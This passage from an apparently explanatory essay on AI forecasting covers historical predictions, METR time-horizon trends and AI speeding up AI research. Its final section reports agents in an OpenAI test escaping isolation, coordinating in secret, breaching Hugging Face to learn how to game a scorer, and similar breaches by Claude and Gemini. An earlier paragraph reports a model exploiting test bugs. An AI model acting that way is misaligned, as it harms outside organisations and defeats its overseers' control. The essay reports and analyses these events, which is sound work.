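These figures count against a mass breakdown, although they begin twenty years after Toffler wrote. They also show that his wording was too loose to rule out much, because three in ten adults under 55 is tens of millions of Americans, and "millions" of people would therefore have been ill in 2000 even if nothing had changed since 1970.

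Toffler was more clearly wrong about the acceleration that was supposed to cause the illness. Curry's Resilience essay points out that Toffler built much of his case on economic growth of 5 to 10 per cent a year, just before growth in rich countries slowed. Population growth also slowed, and airliners stopped getting faster. In *futurist predictions*, Luu graded well-known futurists' records and found most of Toffler's predictions too vague to score, but credited him with an "incredible knack" for picking trends that were about to stop. Toffler's theory about how people respond to rapid change is therefore largely untested. If many of the changes he expected never came, the fact that people coped is weak evidence that they could have coped with those changes.

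The critic Ted Gioia argues in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* that the opposite of future shock happened. He says phones and video feeds numb people by showing them almost exactly what they watched yesterday, while film studios remake old films and the same songs stay popular for years. He agrees that people are getting sicker, but blames stagnation and addiction. One of his readers objected that numbness is what being in shock feels like. Gioia credits the educators Charles Weingartner and Neil Postman with using the term "future shock" in 1963, before Toffler, and they did define it as a "social paralysis". But if both panic and apathy count as symptoms, almost any population will seem to have future shock.

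To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar people who encountered a new technology at different times or speeds. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, came close by comparing American colleges that Facebook reached at different times. They found that its arrival worsened students' mental health, probably because students compared themselves unfavourably with one another. This fits Gioia's complaint about addictive products better than Toffler's about speed, because Facebook might have done the same harm if it had spread over twenty years.

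It also supports Slaughter's objection that Toffler said too little about who was driving change. Slaughter thought this left "shocked" individuals to cope alone, with advice such as keeping some parts of life stable. If harm comes from particular products, regulators can act on those without slowing technology as a whole.

### Engels' pause

Britain during the industrial revolution is the usual example of a society that technology made richer long before most of its people benefited. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Economists from Thomas Malthus to Karl Marx expected wages to stay where they were, though for different reasons. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Someone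 who started work at fifteen in 1790 could have spent a whole working life in this period of slow wage growth. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

Allen explains both periods with a single mechanism. New machines made capital more productive, so its owners earned more, and profit rates rose from about 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. The owners invested much of this income, and in his account that investment eventually ended the resulting inequality. Once they had built enough factories and equipment to catch up with the technology, wages began to rise along with output.

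Other economic historians dispute the figures. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) recalculated the 46 per cent as 39, and noted that Allen's own cost-of-living index would raise the 12 per cent to 18. With newer data, output per worker rose by 15.9 per cent between 1770 and 1820 and real wages by 11.6 per cent. The gap widened after 1820 but was quite small again by 1850. Crafts also found that profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners' rents, and that workers' share of national income barely changed. Two other estimates, which he does not think more reliable, put wage growth between 1780 and 1840 at 35 and 46.5 per cent.

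If Crafts is right, everything grew strikingly slowly. The population was also rising faster than the old economy could have supported, and he estimates that growth that fast would once have cut wages by about a quarter. Economists who use the period as a warning about AI therefore rely on a transfer from workers to capitalists that may not have happened. Their point about the delay is better supported, since it appears in Crafts's figures too. An average also hides what happened to people such as the handloom weavers, whose trade disappeared.

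Protest did little to shorten the pause. Textile workers known as Luddites began breaking machines in 1811, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812. Some historians give more credit to cheaper food, after Parliament repealed its taxes on imported grain in 1846 and American wheat arrived later in the century. Allen can reproduce the main trends without either the repeal or the American wheat, and suspects that the grain taxes were incidental.

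### Nuclear weapons and the evidence of survival

In December 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years at most, through accident, folly or madness. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. There was no nuclear explosion in war or by accident in the ten years after Snow's prediction, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

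This is probably partly because people acted on the warnings. Most countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, and several that could have built a bomb chose not to. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders after the Cuban missile crisis, and later cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads to about 12,000. But luck mattered too. During the crisis, an exhausted Soviet submarine captain apparently wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and by most accounts a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre, correctly guessed that a report of incoming American missiles was false.

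The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 77 years since. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of going that long without nuclear use would have been only 2 per cent (0.95⁷⁷), so the risk was probably lower. But the chance would have been 46 per cent at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, and 93 per cent at 0.1 per cent. The record therefore favours 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only about two to one, although the difference matters greatly to anyone planning for the next few centuries.

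A clean record may be even weaker evidence if the disaster is human extinction. Imagine 1,000 worlds with a 1 per cent yearly risk of a war that kills everyone, and another 1,000 with a risk of 0.1 per cent. After 77 years, about 460 of the more dangerous worlds and 930 of the safer ones still have people in them. Everyone alive in any of these worlds remembers 77 years without such a war. Some philosophers conclude that this memory is no evidence of which kind of world they live in, because nobody could have remembered anything else. Others reply that about twice as many of the safer worlds still have people, so survivors should favour the safer kind by two to one, which is still only weak evidence.

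Smaller accidents and near misses are better evidence because people survive to count them. Most nuclear wars would also leave survivors, so the risk that nobody is left to keep count only partly affects the nuclear record. That problem is more serious for AI that kills everyone. A more basic problem is that nobody has yet run a machine that surpasses people across the board, so we have no years of experience with one to judge the risk by.

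### *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Dennis Meadows published *The Limits to Growth*, which used World3, a computer model of the world economy, to work out how long growth could last. The team warned that if growth in population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years. Population and industrial capacity would then probably fall suddenly.

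The book calculated that known oil reserves would last about twenty years if consumption kept growing exponentially, and the same table gave fifty years if reserves were five times as large. Critics often treat the first figure as a prediction that the world would run out of oil by the early 1990s. In the book's main scenario, the collapse comes well into the twenty-first century, so it is too early to say whether the central warning was wrong.

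In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington compared four scenarios from the model with data on measures such as population, industrial output, food and pollution. The data fitted two scenarios best, and in both, growth stops within roughly the next decade or two. In the first, which assumes twice the natural resources of the original main scenario, pollution then causes a collapse. In the second, exceptionally rapid technological progress leads to a milder decline. The scenario in which society deliberately limits its growth fitted worst.

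This result is much weaker than the confirmation of coming collapse that many news reports described. The scenarios mostly follow similar paths until about 2020 and separate afterwards, so a good fit up to then is little help in choosing between collapse and a mild decline. Even a model with no limits to growth could have fitted some of the same data. The same difficulty arises with the intelligence explosion, where very different futures can share the same first decade.

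The warning affected population growth less than its fame suggests. Growth has fallen from about 2 per cent a year to under 1 per cent, but mainly because women gained schooling and contraception and more children survived, changes that had other causes. China, however, did act partly on such forecasts. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, in *Just One Child* (2008), traced the one-child policy to a group around Song Jian, a missile scientist who had met European researchers using similar models. Chinese birth rates had already fallen by about half in the decade before the policy began. The measures taken to prevent the forecast from coming true did great harm, as officials enforced the policy with compulsory abortions and sterilisations.

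### Dated predictions of machine intelligence

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge and Kurzweil predicted later dates.

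| Forecaster | Prediction | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon | Machines able to do any human work by 1985 | Failed |
| Good | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | A computer passes a demanding Turing test by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | The singularity in about 2045 | Open |

Simon tended to predict achievements correctly but expect them too early. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years later. The period covered by Vinge's prediction ends in just over four years.

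Kurzweil's 2029 prediction looks much more plausible than it did when he made it. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass by 2029, because a machine has no human body or experiences to draw on. Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges who talked to a person and to the language model GPT-4.5 for five minutes took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time, when the researchers had told it to play a particular character. The bet's terms are much harder, with two-hour interviews, so this result doesn't settle it. But Kapor's argument is much weaker now that a model without a body or human experiences has convinced most judges. Passing the test would still not make a machine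 superintelligent, and it would be little evidence for Kurzweil's 2045 prediction.

Sceptics have made bad predictions too. After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at Go. It took nineteen years. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament also underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

Assessments of Kurzweil's overall record differ widely. He has claimed that 86 per cent of his predictions were right, but Luu graded the Wikipedia list cited for that claim and gave him 7 per cent. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu puts the actual annual gain then at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. A reply, *dan luu on futurist predictions*,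 disagrees with how Luu judges such records and says that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had rated Kurzweil's somewhere between "fine" and "mediocre".

Hit rates also mean little without a measure of difficulty. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent, mostly because he bets against other people's rash claims. *the track record of futurists seems fine* puts the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein at about 35 per cent, with the caveat that there is no clear benchmark for a good score. Open Philanthropy describes a more systematic check, in which Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade 100 technology forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had made in 1967 for the year 2000. Fewer than half came true in time, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communications did. Albright thought this was because the steady fall in the cost of computing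 was unusually easy to extrapolate. That is somewhat encouraging for AI forecasts, but only where progress depends on the same kind of trend.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, whether the forecaster was writing in the 1960s or the 2000s. A date twenty years away is close enough to excite people, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later found that this comparison was based on a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged.

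This pattern of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust any forecast based only on its author's intuition that AGI will take about twenty years. It isn't evidence that AGI is far away, because repeated failures by people with no useful method are compatible with almost any arrival date. If AGI arrived in 2030, predictions of "within twenty years" made before 2010 would have been wrong, but later ones would have been right.

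### Which past counts as similar

In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and concluded that technological progress, and eventually human thought, followed a law of acceleration. Fisher and Severini recount that he expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He was wrong about what coal output implied, but around 2025 many people were again expecting runaway progress, this time citing computer chips as evidence.

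Fisher and Severini call people who think AGI is on the way and will profoundly change society "transformationalists", and group their opponents as sceptics. Strong transformationalists think the change inevitable, and weak ones only likely. Weak sceptics forecast the long run too but expect slower growth, whereas strong sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead. Fisher and Severini trace the split to three questions that they think science cannot settle:

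- Can a machine be intelligent at all, and how would anyone know?
- How much of the past should a forecaster use, and how far ahead is it sensible to look?
- Will innovation speed up, continue steadily or stagnate?

Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data he used, have long disagreed about the last two questions despite looking at the same evidence. Both accept that a single technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, in an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil argues that a new technology takes over as each old one levels off, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Modis thinks that progress as a whole also follows an S-curve and that the present is somewhere near its steep middle. His curves have not always done better than Kurzweil's. In 2005 he fitted one to the spread of the internet and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of people, but about 92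 per cent of Americans now use it.

Fisher and Severini are right that data on the past cannot show which curve the next century will follow, but the dispute is less hopeless than they make it seem. Whether a machine can do a chemist's job matters much more to society than whether it truly thinks, and people can test whether it can do the job. Daron Acemoglu, whom they class as a strong sceptic, refuses to forecast AI's economic effects more than ten years ahead. Many current forecasts of AGI fall within ten years, so his caution about the distant future is no reason to ignore them.

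The choice of comparison can matter more than the calculation. Suppose a forecaster lists ten technologies that people feared would destroy civilisation, and none did. A standard rule for small samples adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases, which gives the next technology a 1 in 12 chance of destroying civilisation, or 8 per cent. Another forecaster lists ten meetings between a society and a much more powerful one, and finds that eight went badly for the weaker side. The same rule gives the next meeting a 9 in 12 chance of going badly, or 75 per cent. Both lists could be accurate. The estimates differ because the forecasters disagree about whether advanced AI is more like a new machine or a new population with aims of its own, and they were hoping history would answer that question.

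It is more useful to compare the causes of past outcomes than to count the outcomes. British wages eventually rose, ending Engels' pause, because factory owners needed people to work the machines they had bought. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, because tractors and lorries did their work and farmers had little other use for them. To treat the British case as reassurance about AI, one has to explain what employers would still need people for. Anyone who cites the horses as a warning has to explain why people would be equally powerless, even though they can own shares, vote and go on strike.

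## What measured trends say about the pace

Henry Adams judged the pace of progress largely from coal. Forecasters can now measure AI itself, but "acceleration" may refer to what AI systems can do, how many people use them, how much finished work they help produce, or how much they speed up research on their successors. These can change at very different rates.

### The length of task that AI can finish

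The best-known measure comes from the testing organisation METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR pays specialists to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI attempt the same tasks, plots a curve of its chance of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, and AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

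By this measure, GPT-4 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5 could do ones of about three hours in August 2025 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

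The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the number as five out of 228. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden solutions. The model's horizon ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counts those attempts, and METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable.

Success half the time is also a low standard. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that this standard does not address reliability at all. At 80 per cent success, the horizon of Mythos Preview was only about 4 hours, according to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If a system succeeds 50 per cent of the time at 16 hours and 80 per cent of the time at 4 hours, then on the kind of curve METR fits, its odds of success double each time the task length halves, from 1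 to 1 at 16 hours to 2 to 1 at 8 and 4 to 1 at 4. Odds of 99 to 1 would then require a task of about ten minutes. METR has too few short tasks to check this figure, but Marcus is clearly right about the level of ability. His objection matters less for the pace, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates.

An hour on METR's scale is an hour for a newcomer, such as a freelancer new to the project. The tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can mark the results. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that few of them penalize mistakes, that none involves working with anyone else, and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. He concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace much human work. This is too harsh on the trend, because if all the human times were twice their true values, the horizons would be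 too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The criticism is stronger if the error grows with task length, which is possible when so few tasks are long.

### How the starting year changes the forecast

METR's original paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks and got a doubling time of 131 days counting from 2023, or 89 days counting from 2024.

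The choice makes a large difference even one year ahead. The table projects Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon forward to February 2027, and does the same for both ends of METR's confidence interval for that model, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours.

| Doubling time | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 39 hours | 16 hours | 217 hours |
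| 131 days | 83 hours | 34 hours | 455 hours |
| Four months | 96 hours | 40 hours | 528 hours |
| 89 days | 206 hours | 86 hours | 1,133 hours |

In forty-hour weeks, the first column ranges from one week of work to five. The whole table ranges from two days to more than six months. David Rein of METR called the measurement for Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy".

A trend that starts in 2024 reflects current methods but covers few models and a short period. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The horizons alone don't show whether these models brought a single large gain or whether developers will keep finding gains of that size. In the first case the recent trend will overstate future progress, and in the second the trend since 2019 will understate it.

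### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning.

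A straight line on the index can correspond to exponential growth in other units. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. This only weakly supports the four-month estimate, because both measures rely on tidy tasks that are easy to mark.

In a separate comparison of four measures of capability, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models. It judged curves by how well they predicted data it had not used to fit them. Progress therefore probably sped up around 2024, but it is harder to tell whether it sped up again in 2026.

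Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how much the measured speed-up in Anthropic's own version of the index depends on where Anthropic splits the data. If the new trend starts at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. If it starts at the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28-fold. The larger figure comes almost entirely from the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and one unusually good model dominates a trend that short, though it would have little effect over several years.

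A total can also grow faster each year when none of its parts does. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company earns 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total.

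### Use and finished work

Firms are taking up AI much more slowly than it is improving. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms telling the US Census Bureau in its regular survey that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Half of firms will use AI in just under five years if the share keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, or in under three years if it keeps growing by the same proportion.

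The bureau used to ask only about AI in the production of goods and services, which gave figures about half as high. Joining the old series to the new one therefore produces a jump in adoption that comes from the change in wording. The survey also counts a bakery that uses AI to write its menus the same way as a bank that has rebuilt its lending around AI.

Even when people use AI heavily, much of the gain can be lost before it reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) distinguished gains in speed from gains in value, partly because people use AI for extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing. For example, a programmer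 who finishes a week's work in two days and spends the other three on features nobody wants produces little extra value. These findings are good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the later stages of adoption hold back the earlier ones.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an economic singularity, in which growth keeps accelerating as computers do more and more of the work. He argued that this depends on how easily cheap computing can replace everything else the economy needs. Suppose the price of computing halves. If firms respond by buying three times as much, their spending on it rises by 50%, and computing becomes a larger part of the economy. If they buy only 50% more, their spending on it falls by 25%, and the parts of the economy that improve slowly matter more than before.

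Nordhaus ran seven tests for an approaching singularity, including whether productivity growth was speeding up. Five did not support the idea. The other two did, but extrapolating their trends put the singularity about a century or more away.

His data predate the boom in language models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the price of a unit of computing fell by a third each year, spending on it would still grow by about two-thirds a year. Tests of whether computing takes a growing share of spending would therefore probably give a stronger signal today. But developers buy chips in the hope of future demand, so the growth in investment does not show that productivity has surged yet.

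### Whether AI speeds up its own development

AI could spread slowly through the economy and still speed up AI research, because a handful of companies do most of that research and adopt new models at once. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding tools alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree.

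In one common economic model, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is a third, eight times as much code gives twice as much research (8 to the power ⅓ is 2). But if three-quarters of that code is padding and low-value features, the useful amount has only doubled, and research output rises by 26 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on the quality of the code, which line counts don't measure.

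Anthropic's employees give much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using its best internal model said that AI made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had doubted an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, that claim would mean that Anthropic would lose nothing by giving up all its AI tools if its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

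People are poor judges of such gains. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. METR's second experiment missed the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so its estimate of the gain was probably too low (METR, 2026).

Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, cites Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. A share of tasks can also differ greatly from a share of effort. If those tasks had taken up a tenth of researchers' time, handing them over entirely would make research just 11 per cent faster.

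METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in its review of the company's February risk report. It found that a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions gave little evidence of the level of risk. It also pointed out that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR's test on a real research problem produced more modest results. The problem comes from a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1 per cent gain costs people about $2,500 in labour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made the training about 1 and 1.5 per cent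 faster, while two older models produced no gain. People would have achieved about 4 per cent for the same money. But the models started from a highly optimised record, and the newer models' improvement over the older ones suggests the result could soon be out of date.

### METR's inspection of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the feedback loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating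 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

On Anthropic's version of the index, growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it considers this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR read the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. METR's figure is probably the better guide, because it includes newer models that outsiders have never seen. Using only the public models, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump in otherwise steady progress.

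There are several reasons to treat the doubling with caution. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the speed-up may not extend to messy tasks, and that earlier progress may have looked slower than it was. The effect of underestimating earlier progress could be large. If Anthropic is now gaining 29 points a year, that is 1.9 times an earlier pace of 15 points but only 1.45 times a pace of 20. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but a company can also speed up by hiring more researchers or running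 more experiments.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but the secrecy leaves governments relying on METR's judgement about an important number for AI policy.

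### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Doubling the pace of research does not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. Suppose each generation of models takes 50% more research than the one before, and the first takes 12 months. If every generation makes research twice as fast, the next two take 9 months and just under 7. The times keep shrinking, and all the generations together would fit into 48 months if nothing else got in the way. If every generation makes research only 1.3 times as fast, the next two take almost 14 months and then 16, and the times keep growing. AI speeds up research in both cases, so telling which one applies also requires knowing how quickly the problems are getting harder.

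METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously limit progress in the next twelve months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the inspection.

Naam thinks the benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. In records of work inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Time horizons inferred from the Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

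A constant gap would only delay the forecasts, by about 20 months for a factor of 33, which is about five doublings at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If so, the benchmarks exaggerate the pace of progress as well as the level. But people also change what they ask AI to do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers are giving it longer and more complex tasks. If they used to keep the trickiest ten-minute jobs for themselves and now hand them over, the success rate on ten-minute jobs can stay flat while the AI improves.

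The same records show that AI still does little high-level planning at OpenAI. It could therefore speed up experiments a great deal while people still decide which ones are worth running. Whether those decisions become a bottleneck depends on how many experiments better judgement can make unnecessary, and a benchmark of well-specified tasks barely measures judgement.

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and other researchers published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. According to the magazine *Exame*, it includes tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. A three-month project is about 500 hours, or 5.4 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. On METR's trend, AI would reach that point near the end of 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months,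 and in spring 2029 if it doubles every seven. Both dates assume that skill on tidy software tasks carries over to research, which Naam disputes.

These forecasts are relevant to the mismatch of pace because faster progress would leave developers less time to find out what goals the systems will have. The forecasts can't be used to predict those goals, since systems with quite different goals can earn the same scores.

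## What has happened so far: incidents, jobs and the response of institutions

AI systems' behaviour when a task goes wrong is better evidence of their goals than their test scores. During 2026 several developers disclosed that their *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by running programs and using the internet, had entered other organisations' computers without permission. These incidents are the most direct evidence so far on the conflict of interests. The evidence on the mismatch of pace includes how long developers took to notice the incidents, how hiring has changed and how quickly governments act.

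### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It gave agents puzzles from a collection called ExploitGym, and each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to contact one another, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

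Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

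The agents were trying to cheat. There were 198 puzzles, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the puzzles that agents discussed on the board. Agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the puzzles, but they believed an automated scorer would also check their method. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

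OpenAI had several chances to notice. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training, and by late May an OpenAI team had seen the messages and the forbidden internet access. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the message board. Their repairs accidentally erased it, and testing resumed. Agents rebuilt the board on 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

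Hugging Face was quicker than OpenAI, detecting the intrusion within days and announcing it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

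The harm was small for an attack on this scale. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that anyone had altered its public models and datasets. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says they did not affect customer data.

Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from the attacker. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. The attacking agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products, so in this case safeguards slowed the defenders more than the attackers.

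### Similar incidents at other developers

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at the other large developers. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, which the company did not name. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the misconfigured tests back to April. Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

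| Developer | Organisations entered | When | Developer's disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
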